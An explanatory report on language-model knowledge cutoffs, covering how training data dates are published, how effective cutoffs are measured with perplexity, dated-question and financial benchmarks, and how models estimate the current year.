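# Knowledge cutoffs in language models and their errors about the current state of AI research

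## What a knowledge cutoff is and why it matters for questions about AI

A knowledge cutoff is the date at which a language model's training data ends. A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Nearly all of a model's information about the world comes from its training data, so it has no built-in knowledge of anything later. People keep asking it questions for months or years after the cutoff.

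For many subjects, the delay does little harm. A model with a 2024 cutoff can still explain photosynthesis, for example. It is more likely to be wrong about AI, because the leading systems and best results can change several times between its cutoff and the day someone asks. The model may then describe outdated systems and results as current, and it may treat a true report of a newer system as a mistake.

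### From training data to daily use

Developers first collect text. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, describes the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. The mix may also include some material from users. The company then filters the data and removes duplicates.

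Next is pretraining, in which the model predicts each next piece of the text and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the errors. Facts end up in the weights as a by-product, because a model that has stored the name of a country's capital better predicts sentences about that country. In post-training, the developer uses a much smaller body of material, such as example conversations and graded tasks, to turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. The developer then tests the model and releases it.

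Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the vast majority of providers do not change a model's weights after its release date. Customers often want a model to stay the same. For example, OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists "snapshots" of that model, one of the company's flagships, which lock in one version so that its behaviour remains consistent.

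Conversations do not change the weights either. If a user mentions on Monday that a new system has come out, a new conversation on Tuesday starts without that fact, unless the product saved a note and added it to the new conversation. A search tool likewise adds newer text to the model's input for one conversation, without changing the weights.

A developer's published cutoff date is approximate. Paleka and colleagues point out that it may refer only to the pretraining data, and that post-training can add a little information from after that date. Only tests can show where a model's knowledge of a given subject stops.

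### Why developers do not retrain every week

Cost is the most obvious reason developers don't repeat a large training run just to add a week of news. Researchers at Stanford University and the research institute Epoch AI projected in 2024 that training the largest systems would cost billions of dollars by 2027.

A retrained model would also have to be tested again. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions to look for misleading behaviour, 1,350 pairs of politically opposed requests, and factual questions on 41 subjects. It also tested whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Test results can delay a release or change its terms. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September 2026, describes how the company first suspected that GPT-6 Astra had reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks, then gathered more evidence and concluded that the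 model needed stronger safeguards.

Another option is to continue training the existing model on the new text alone. This appears to require less computation, but it leads to what researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training on the new text changes the same weights that hold the older knowledge, and the model loses some of what it could do before. Mixing old text back in limits the loss but adds back some of the computation. Other methods train only a small set of added weights, which takes much less computation but does not fully prevent forgetting.

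A new model name is a poor guide to the age of the model's training data. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), a search-marketing blog's fact-check of published cutoff dates, lists the same cutoff of 31 August 2025 for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, although OpenAI released them between December 2025 and March 2026. Developers probably reuse one pretrained model for several releases and change the post-training, though matching dates do not prove this.

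### The two parts of the gap

The gap is the time between the end of a model's knowledge and the moment somebody asks it a question. It has two parts:

gap = (release − cutoff) + (question − release)

Training and testing take up the time between a model's cutoff and its release. That time is fixed once the model is out, and anyone can look it up. The time from release to a user's question grows every day, and for a model that stays in use for long enough, it becomes the larger of the two. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, seven months after its October 2023 cutoff. According to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates*, OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026, another 21 months, which brought the total gap to 28 months. Newer models will also stay in use long after their cutoffs. On its page *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic commits to keeping that model available until at least 1 September 2027,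 15 months after its June 2026 cutoff.

The table counts from calendar month to calendar month, so each figure can be off by up to a month.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Months, cutoff to release | Months, release to December 2026 | Whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | September 2024 | August 2025 | 11 | 16 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | February 2026 | July 2026 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
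| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | April 2026 | September 2026 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | January 2026 | April 2026 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | November 2026 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | January 2025 | February 2026 | 13 | 10 | 23 |
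| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | January 2025 | May 2026 | 16 | 7 | 23 |

Most of the cutoffs come from the developers' own pages. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the cutoffs for the two older Claude models, and its *Models overview* gives those for the two newer ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the release date of 9 November. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives that model's cutoff as 16 February 2026, and the software company Box gives its release date as 9 July. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* confirms September for GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-5 and Gemini rows and the release months of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 come second-hand from *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates*, whose compiler checked developers' documentation in June 2026.

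Anthropic publishes two dates for each model: the end of its training data and an often earlier date up to which Anthropic considers the model's knowledge reliable. For Claude Haiku 4.5, these are July 2025 and February 2025. The table uses the end of the training data where both dates are available, but the overview gives only one date for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2.

Two newer model families are missing because this report has no confirmed cutoff for either. Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol launched in November 2026, and Google has moved on to Gemini 4. The developer's documentation is the place to look for their cutoff dates, and it is worth checking for the models in the other rows too.

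In 2025 Paleka and colleagues observed that cutoffs were moving closer to release dates. The OpenAI rows support this, with the gap falling from 11 months to 5, but in Google's rows the gap grows. A later release date therefore doesn't guarantee more recent training data. Gemini 3.5 Flash was released in May 2026 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February, but Gemini's training data stops seven months before Claude's.

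### Not knowing, and not allowing for it

Suppose that in December 2026 somebody asks "What is the best AI model?" of a model whose training data ends in January 2026, with no search tool and no date in the conversation. Here is one answer it might give, invented for illustration:

> The best AI model is Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 close behind.

And here is another:

> The strongest models I know of are Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025. My training data ends around January 2026, and people normally use a model for many months after that, so newer and better ones have probably come out. The developers' current model pages will list them.

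Both answers name the same two outdated models, and neither mentions Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a failure to know a recent result, and only new information can correct it, because the missing names can't be worked out by reasoning.

The first answer also leaves no room for results outside the training data, and it presents the state of AI in January 2026 as current. The model could have avoided this mistake without any newer information. Models are released after their cutoff, and the public uses them after release, so users always ask at a later date than the training data describes. The shortest gap between cutoff and release in the table is about three months. This model's training data would also cover the launches of GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December, and that sequence alone made a successor by the following summer very likely.

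The difference matters most when the user tells the model about a recent development. Suppose the same person mentions that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. A model with only the first failure can treat the report as plausible, work with it, and suggest checking it if much depends on it. A model that also has the second may reply that no such system exists and that the user must mean GPT-5. The user was right, so if they trust the model over their own memory, they end up worse informed than before.

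An answer that names no models because things may have changed is too cautious to be of much use. The second sample answer is better because it names models and dates the information, which gives the reader something to check.

### Why AI is a hard subject for these models

AI can change a great deal after a model's training cutoff. GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff is 30 April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. Its release list then shows GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and the two GPT-6.2 models followed in November. That makes eight language models from one company in the first seven months or so after the cutoff.

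Some of these steps are large. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model with Fable 5.1, which came out ten weeks earlier. Scores rose from 17.9% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance work projects; from 32.4% to 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test; and from 65.6% to 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Anthropic was reporting on its own product and chose which tests to show, so these figures may overstate the improvement, but even somewhat smaller gains would be large for ten weeks.

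Both Fable models have a stated cutoff of June 2026, before either was released. Someone who asks Fable 5.2 without search how well AI systems handle freelance projects can expect a figure from June 2026 or earlier, and Fable 5.2's own score may well be higher.

That oddity is specific to AI. A model's training data ends before its release, so it contains no reviews of the finished model and no record of how it performs in use. Most of the text about AI in the data is older still, because writers have had years to produce articles, papers and forum threads about the systems of 2023, but only weeks to cover those released just before the cutoff. Some of the synthetic data presumably adds to the imbalance, because the models that generated it had their own cutoffs.

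Claude Opus 4.7, for example, has a stated cutoff of January 2026. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, came out the following month, so the newest Opus model available to the public by the cutoff was Opus 4.5, two versions back. When Opus 4.7 lists the limits of current language models, it draws on descriptions of weaker systems, and a claim that AI cannot yet do some task may be false of Opus 4.7 itself. A model can learn its own name from post-training or from the system prompt, the text that an operator places before the conversation. It does not learn from either how its abilities compare with those of the models in its training data unless somebody includes that comparison.

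## Finding where a model's knowledge ends

One can find the date at which a model's knowledge ends by looking up the developer's stated cutoff, asking the model, or testing it with questions about dated events. These methods often give different dates, sometimes more than two years apart, so anyone asking a model about AI needs to know which date to trust.

### The developer's date

A model's stated cutoff is quick to look up if the developer has published one. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) listed 35 models in *LLMLagBench* and found no stated cutoff for 12 of them, including models from Amazon, DeepSeek and Mistral. For AI21's Jamba Large 1.7, they found two cutoffs in different documents, March 2024 and August 2024.

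Anthropic discloses more than most developers, giving both of the dates described earlier for many of its models. It calls them the "reliable knowledge cutoff" and the "training data cutoff". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists January 2025 and July 2025, respectively. The gap between the two dates varies. Anthropic lists dates three months apart for Claude Opus 4.5 (May and August 2025), while its *Claude Opus 5* lists May 2026 for both.

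A model's knowledge should include almost nothing from after its training data cutoff. Its knowledge of the period between the earlier date and this cutoff may be incomplete, so a correct answer about one new result doesn't guarantee that its knowledge includes the next.

Anthropic's documents give three different cutoff dates, spread over eight months, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out in February 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* lists August 2025 as the model's reliable cutoff and January 2026 as its training data cutoff. Anthropic's help page states that the model "was trained on data up until August 2025", which gives the reliable cutoff date as the end of the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability document for Sonnet 4.6, describes public internet data "up to May 2025".

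The system card also lists non-public data, material from contractors and data generated inside Anthropic, which might explain part of the spread. But these sources seem unlikely to give a model reliable knowledge of August if its public web data stopped in May. At least one of these dates is probably wrong, or Anthropic means something different by it.

The help page isn't consistent across models either. For Opus 4.5, it lists August 2025, which is the model's training data cutoff, not its reliable cutoff. Readers can't tell from the page which kind of date it lists.

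The newest models often have only one published date. The table on the Sonnet 4.6 page has a single "Knowledge cutoff" column, which lists June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. It lists August 2025 for Sonnet 4.6, which is that model's reliable date, so June 2026 is probably the reliable date for the newer models too, and their training data may run later. Anthropic refers readers of its models overview to its Transparency Hub for both dates, but in October 2026 the Hub's entries for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 contained no cutoff.

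### Matching a model to old versions of a page

Even a correct stated cutoff gives only the date the training data ends, and the model's knowledge of a given subject may end earlier. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date that knowledge reaches, and a method for finding it without access to the training data. The method measures the effective cutoff separately for each source, such as Wikipedia, by finding the date of the version that best matches the model.

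Their main test used 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia pages. For each page they downloaded one version per month from April 2016 to April 2023. The versions of a page share most of their text and differ where editors added, removed or corrected something. If a model learned mostly from the 2019 version, it should predict the 2019 wording better than the 2022 wording.

The measure of "easier to predict" is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each next token, a token being a word or part of a word. For a text of N tokens,

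perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Text that closely resembles the training data tends to have low perplexity.

Cheng and colleagues computed the perplexity of the first 512 tokens of every version. They averaged the values for each month after dropping the highest and lowest 2.5%, because a page sometimes turns into a bare redirect for a month. They then rescaled each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1 and took the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff. Some curves have a broad dip instead of a sharp minimum, and for those the result is a range of months.

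Because a news article is normally published once and not updated, the team interpreted perplexity on news slightly differently. They took 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020 and looked for the month in which perplexity began to rise. For models whose web data ended in 2020, perplexity rose in early 2020, as expected.

The models in the study date from early 2024 or before, so their cutoffs are old, but it is still interesting how far some of them were from the dates of the training data. GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, three early open models, were trained on the Pile, a dataset that contained a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. Their curves had a sharp minimum in exactly that month. The training data for RedPajamas, a later open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its minimum fell in mid-2019, almost four years earlier.

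To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of training data for text resembling each Wikipedia page. They matched each result to whichever monthly version of the page differed from it by the fewest character edits, and found two causes.

One is old text in new web crawls. Many training sets draw on CommonCrawl, a public archive of regularly collected web pages. A 2023 crawl also picks up pages unchanged since 2016, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. In the RedPajamas data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, even though the dataset also included a complete 2023 copy of Wikipedia.

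The other cause is duplicates that developers fail to remove from the data. Their filters often miss two versions of a page that differ only in spacing or in the numbering of citations. Older versions have had more time to spread, so more copies of them survive. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's own site from their data, but the model's curve still had its minimum around January 2020 because the data included copies of Wikipedia pages from other sites.

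Comparing two versions of Pythia strengthens the case. The Pile includes the March 2020 Wikipedia three times by design. When Cheng and colleagues tested a Pythia model trained on a deduplicated Pile, the sharp minimum was gone and the effective cutoff had moved earlier. In this case, deduplication had removed the extra weight on the newest version.

These checks were possible only because the training data was public. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article from the institute that develops the open OLMo models, Marone explains that the team also applied the method to some closed models but could not verify the results. Nobody outside the companies can say whether today's closed models have the same problem, but they may, because developers still use web text and filter it for duplicates. A model with this problem might repeat the ranking from a 2024 article on "the best language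 models", even though it was also trained on the 2026 update, because the older version was copied more widely.

### Questions about dated events

Measuring perplexity requires a model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Pęzik and colleagues built their test on asking the model questions, which anyone can do.

They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them. They checked every draft by hand and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the news broke. For example, they kept a question about the final score of a 2023 tennis match but rejected one about the date of a festival that falls on the same day every year. The final set has about seven questions for each week of the period.

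Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". A second language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matched the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its grades agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83).

The last step is to find where the average grade shifts. Pęzik and colleagues put the grades in order of event date and ran an algorithm called PELT, which divides the series into segments separated by breaks. It picks the division that minimizes the total error from describing each segment by its average, plus a fixed penalty for each additional break. The penalty keeps the algorithm from adding a break at every small fluctuation, so breaks appear only where the average shifts enough to justify them. There can be several breaks or none.

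Here are seven of the 35 models, all from 2025 or earlier:

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Breaks in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
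| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. The last drop marks the end of its knowledge, a month before the cutoff Anthropic gives. The earlier drop is harder to interpret, but Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the model may have had its main training on data up to early 2023 and then a lighter update.

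There is reason to doubt that a break marks the end of a training phase. More than a dozen of the 35 models, from nine developers, show a break in February 2023, and it is unlikely that all nine companies ended a training phase in the same month. The questions may get harder from that point, or there may be less of the web text that all of these companies collect. Either way, a break shared by many unrelated models is weak evidence about any one of them.

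Refusals also complicate the measurement, because a model that knows an answer but declines to give it gets the same grade as a model that doesn't know. Pęzik and colleagues therefore track refusals separately, but a refusal rate doesn't show how many of the declined questions the model could have answered. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 28.7% of questions in the first period, 46.8% in the second and 95.1% in the third. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, declined only 32.2% of questions about events after its break. Its average grade on those questions was 0.19, so most of the answers it gave must have been wrong.

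The method also depends on the model having enough knowledge. Google states an August 2024 cutoff for both Gemma 3 models in the test. The algorithm placed the last break in May 2024 for the larger model and in January 2024 for the 4B version, which averaged only 0.36 in its better period. It found no break for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which scored close to zero throughout.

### What the model itself reports

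Asking a model for its cutoff date is the easiest method and the least dependable. Of the 23 models in Pęzik and colleagues' comparison that have a cutoff date from the developer, six gave the same date when asked and the other 17 gave an earlier one.

Some of the errors are large. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, almost three years before OpenAI's date. September 2021 is the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older OpenAI model. Three other models in the comparison also gave that date, one of them with 2023 as a second answer. The most likely explanation is that later models learned the date from the many web pages in which early versions of ChatGPT state their own cutoff. A model has no record of its own training, so unless the developer teaches it the date or includes it in the system prompt, it can only give an answer that is probable given its training text.

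A model that is wrong about its cutoff might still recognise whether it knows the answer to a particular question. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* with FinDendro, a benchmark of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. The facts are monthly figures such as inflation and exchange rates, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve.

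For each fact, the model first had to choose the correct value from four options for numbers or three for rate decisions. A separate question listed each value twice, once with the words "I know this value" and once with an admission of guessing, so the model's choice showed whether it claimed to know the value.

Many economic figures barely change from month to month, so a model could score well by repeating the previous value. Qian and colleagues found that this works for 47% of the numerical facts and excluded those from the accuracy score. The Fed left rates unchanged in 78% of the months, so the researchers gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight. Guessing would score about 27% on the 1,340 facts that remained after these controls.

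GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but reported knowing only 38% of the full set. These percentages cover different sets of facts, so the gap between them is only approximate. A more direct measure also suggests that GPT-5 underreports its knowledge. It gave correct answers for 61% of the facts it reported not knowing. In one case, it reported not knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then guessed the correct price, 55.51 dollars.

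Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, overstated its knowledge. Its accuracy fell to about chance after the second quarter of 2021, but it continued to claim knowledge until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters longer. Two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but scored 36% and 37%. Some models therefore overstate what they know, while others understate it.

All four of the larger models were more accurate on facts they claimed to know than on those they said they didn't know. The difference was widest for GPT-4o, at 83% against 34%. But these claims change easily with the wording of the prompt. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the month before, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%.

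Qian and colleagues used a model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 as a baseline for finding where its knowledge ends. They placed the boundary at the last quarter in which the model's average accuracy over two quarters stays above the midpoint between that baseline and chance. For GPT-5, this gave the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's date of September 2024. Lowering the threshold widened GPT-4o's gap between the end of its knowledge and the end of its claims from one quarter to six, but hardly changed Llama's.

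The two benchmarks give end dates for Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge that are more than two years apart. Its last break on news questions is in September 2023, while its knowledge of financial facts ends in mid-2021. Exact monthly figures probably appear in far fewer texts than major news stories do, and the two tests use different questions and different rules for finding the end. A boundary measured on news or share prices is therefore a poor guide to what the same model knows about AI research.

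### Thin coverage of the last months

By a model's cutoff, people have had only weeks to write about AI systems and research results released just before it. If a laboratory publishes a result in March, the training data of a model with an April cutoff can include the paper, the announcement and some news coverage, but not the comparisons, tutorials and copies that appear later.

Suppose people write 100 pages about a typical result in its first month and 20 in each later month (the numbers are invented). At the cutoff, the training data has 100 + 11 × 20 = 320 pages on a result from a year earlier, but only 100 on an equally important result from the last month, which is less than a third as much. More people write about AI each year, which offsets some of this difference, but results from the last months before the cutoff still get less coverage unless the field grows very fast.

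Hung (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, also says that accuracy drops towards the cutoff because others have had too little time to cite, index and redistribute recent material. Hung credits this explanation to Cheng and colleagues, but their experiments measured which version of a page a model matches best. This is related but doesn't establish how much text a model has seen about each month. The explanation is plausible, and direct measurements of it are hard to find.

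Some indirect evidence suggests that training data is thin for the last months before a cutoff. In the figures from Pęzik and colleagues, the last break comes before the developer's cutoff date for 17 of the 23 models that have one, in the same month for three, and later for three. Anthropic's reliable cutoffs also tend to precede its training data cutoffs by several months. Opus 5 has the same month for both, which suggests either that a developer can correct for the problem or that Anthropic now determines the dates differently.

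It is wise to distrust a model even on AI results from the three to six months before its stated cutoff.

### A quarter-by-quarter test for AI research

The published benchmarks cover general news and finance, and their results become outdated as new models are released. Someone who relies on a particular model for questions about AI can run their own small test in an afternoon.

1. Write ten questions for each quarter, from about 18 months before the stated cutoff to at least one full quarter after it. Each should ask about one AI result or release with a clear publication date. Mix the topics, since ten questions about one company would measure knowledge of that company.

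2. Give four possible answers to each and put the right one in a random position. Leave out any question that a reader could answer from older knowledge.

3. Turn off search and memory, and ask each question in a new conversation. Tell the model to choose one option even if it has to guess.

4. Count the correct answers per quarter and look for the point where they fall towards chance, which is 25%.

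The second step takes the most care. A usable question for the first quarter of 2026 is what Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, when Anthropic released it. The options are 73.6%, 76.6%, 79.6% and 82.6%, and Anthropic's system card gives 79.6%. The previous Sonnet model had scored 77.2%, so a model that knew only that figure and picked the nearest option would get the question wrong. If the right answer had been the option nearest to 77.2%, the question would be useless, because the same model would get it right without knowing the new score.

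It's also best to avoid figures that were later corrected, because either the original or the corrected number could be in the training data. For example, Anthropic first reported 74.72% for Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp, a web research test, and changed it to 74.01% in March 2026.

The FinDendro results justify the instruction to guess. If GPT-5 had been allowed to decline, it would have appeared not to know much of what it knew.

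Suppose the model has a stated cutoff of January 2026 and produces these invented results:

| Quarter | Correct out of 10 | Average with the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, third | 9 | – |
| 2024, fourth | 8 | 85% |
| 2025, first | 8 | 80% |
| 2025, second | 8 | 80% |
| 2025, third | 6 | 70% |
| 2025, fourth | 4 | 50% |
| 2026, first | 2 | 30% |
| 2026, second | 3 | 25% |

The first four quarters give a baseline of 33 out of 40, or 82.5%. The midpoint between that and chance is (82.5 + 25) / 2, or about 54%. The two-quarter average last exceeds this level in the third quarter of 2025, so the effective cutoff for AI research is around September 2025, four months before the stated cutoff.

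The result is rough because each quarter has only ten questions. A model that always guesses would get four or more right about 22% of the time, so the four correct answers in the last quarter of 2025 may be due to chance. Guessing would produce six or more correct answers only about 2% of the time, so the third-quarter score is stronger evidence of knowledge. The 50% average is also close enough to the 54% line that replacing a few questions could have moved the boundary to December. Using four times as many questions would halve the margin of error.

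Other patterns need a different reading:

- If accuracy falls gradually over several quarters, as it does here, thin coverage is a likely cause. The model will know the most famous results of those months and miss the rest.
- If accuracy is close to 25% in every quarter, the questions are too obscure for this model. Better-known results may still show a break.
- If accuracy stays high for quarters after the model's release, search is probably still on, or the right answers are too easy to guess.
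- If accuracy drops in one quarter and recovers in the next, the questions for that quarter were probably harder. Running the same set on a second model with a later cutoff will show whether it stumbles there too.

The result applies only to the topics the questions cover. A model may know about product launches up to the last month of its training data but little about interpretability research from the six months before that, so a person who works in one subfield should draw most of the questions from that subfield. The test also measures only what the model knows, and a model with a late effective cutoff can still misjudge how much has happened since.

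## Estimating today's date from inside the model

A model needs an estimate of today's date to judge how old its knowledge is. If nobody supplies the date, the model tends to assume one at the end of its training text or a few years before. People always ask their questions later than that, so the estimate is too early. The model can correct much of this error by reasoning about how long developers take to release models and how long people use them.

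Two forum threads from spring 2025 show this error in ordinary use. In *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?* (2025), a user of the code editor Cursor reports that Claude Sonnet 4 kept adding "2024" to its web searches in late May 2025, which would favour older pages. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a user quotes reasoning in which the model described some dates from 2025 as "far in the future" and attributed them to the computer's clock.

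Some models receive a date without the user's knowledge. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) explains that the chat templates of many open models, which format a conversation into the model's input, automatically insert the current date. The date can affect answers that have nothing to do with time. When Zahran and colleagues swapped one date from 2024–2026 for another, a median of 6.6% of answers to test questions switched between right and wrong, though overall accuracy barely changed.

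Commercial services may add a date too. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API and got the right day, 15 August 2025. A model is unlikely to name the exact day unless something has supplied it, so anyone can repeat this check.

### The year implied by verb tense

To find out what year a model assumes without such help, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used two measures. The first relies on grammar. They gave a model the words "In [year] there" and looked at the probabilities of the next word. After "In 1960 there", the natural continuation is "was", while a year in the future calls for "will". The associative year is the first year for which

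P(was or were) < P(is, are or will)

These five words accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average in every model tested, so ignoring the rest loses little.

The team ran the test on 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. The associative year differed from the end of the pretraining data by an average of 0.85 years, or about ten months. Four models matched the year exactly, eight were one or two years early, and OLMo2-7B was a year late. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, but OLMo2-7B then placed the present in January 2029, five years too late.

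Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method missed the end of the training data by 2.71 years on the same 13 models. The comparison is a little unfair, because that method identifies the versions of Wikipedia pages that a model matches best, and those versions may be old.

Verb tense probably works so well because people write about a year in the present or future tense until it ends and in the past tense afterward. Van Adrichem and colleagues checked this against the training data of Ai2's OLMo2 models, which are pretrained in two stages, first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, higher-quality mix. Based on counts of the verbs following "In [year] there", the switch from past to present tense came at 2020 in a sample of the first-stage data and at 2024 in the second-stage data. The models' own switch points also moved later, from 2021 and 2022 after the first stage to 2023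 and 2024 after the second.

The researchers also found where OLMo2-7B stores the link between year and tense. Each layer of a model computes a long list of numbers for every token in a prompt. The researchers took the numbers at the last token of the year and replaced their value along a single direction with the value from a prompt about another year. The verb's tense usually changed to fit that year. Replacing the value along a random direction did not have this effect.

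### The year a model states

The second measure, the declarative year, is the year the model outputs when asked for the current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the answers to ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?"

Base models were bad at estimating the current date. OLMo2's pretraining data ends in December 2023, but the 1-billion-parameter version's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts. The 7-billion-parameter version's answers averaged 2016. Both models assigned low probability to their answers, only about 6% on average.

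That changed with supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, in which a model learns from example conversations. Both versions then answered 2023 to every prompt, giving that year average probabilities of 60% and 53%. Later post-training steps made little difference.

To find the cause of the change, the team repeated the fine-tuning of the smaller model with altered examples. In one run they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which took out nearly all years. The model still became consistent, but its answer was 2021. In eight other runs they kept the examples and shifted all the years by a fixed amount, and the model's answer shifted with them. When they added 200 years, the answer was 2223. Learning to follow instructions seems to make the model give a consistent answer, while the years in the examples determine which year it gives. A developer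 who reuses old example conversations may therefore get a model that gives an old year.

The declarative year also seems to have no fixed place in the model. When the researchers blocked parts of the computation, which parts mattered depended on the question's wording. For verb tense, the tokens of the year mattered most.

### Attempts to change both years

If both measures relied on the same internal representation of the present, changing one should change the other. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this in three ways on the smaller OLMo2 model.

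The simplest method was a system prompt that read "The current year is" followed by a target year, tested for all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A version of the model whose fine-tuning had included such a prompt output the exact target year in 94.6% of cases, but its associative year matched in only 1.7%. Without such a prompt in fine-tuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

They also measured the associative year of the eight models with shifted fine-tuning data, and it matched the target in one of them. The third method, weight editing, changes selected weights to replace one association with another. When the edit was aimed at the stated year, that year matched all eight targets, but the associative year stayed between 2020 and 2023. When the edit was aimed at verb tense, the associative year came within six years of every target, but the stated year remained 2022 or 2023.

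The table gives the associative year after each attempt to move it.

| Target year | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Weight edit aimed at tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2223 |

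The 1.7% success rate probably understates how well system prompts work in practice. It represents six of 351 target years, and hardly anyone would deploy a model with a prompt that gives the year as 1924 or 2190. The associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so all six matches must fall within those 12 years. That is a success rate of about half for the targets that resemble real use. One or two of the matches may have required no change, because the associative year was already near 2023.

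The table also suggests that the associative year moves forward more easily than backward. Fine-tuning moved it to 2040 when the target was 2041, but never earlier than 2020. That helps ordinary users, who need a model to move forward by a year or two.

Larger models gave mixed results with system prompts. Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time, and its verb tense matched that year for 53.3% of targets, the best result of any model. Qwen3.5-9B also stated the right year every time, but its associative year matched in only 1.1% of cases. Gemma3-27B scored below 30% on both measures. The team did not try fine-tuning or weight editing on these models, and it tested no model with more than 27 billion parameters.

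### Whether the assumed year affects answers about AI

A model that chooses the right verb tense could still be wrong about the current state of AI research. For example, it could correctly write "In 2025 there was" and still name a system from 2023 as the best available. Its answers about AI research depend more on which of several remembered facts it treats as current.

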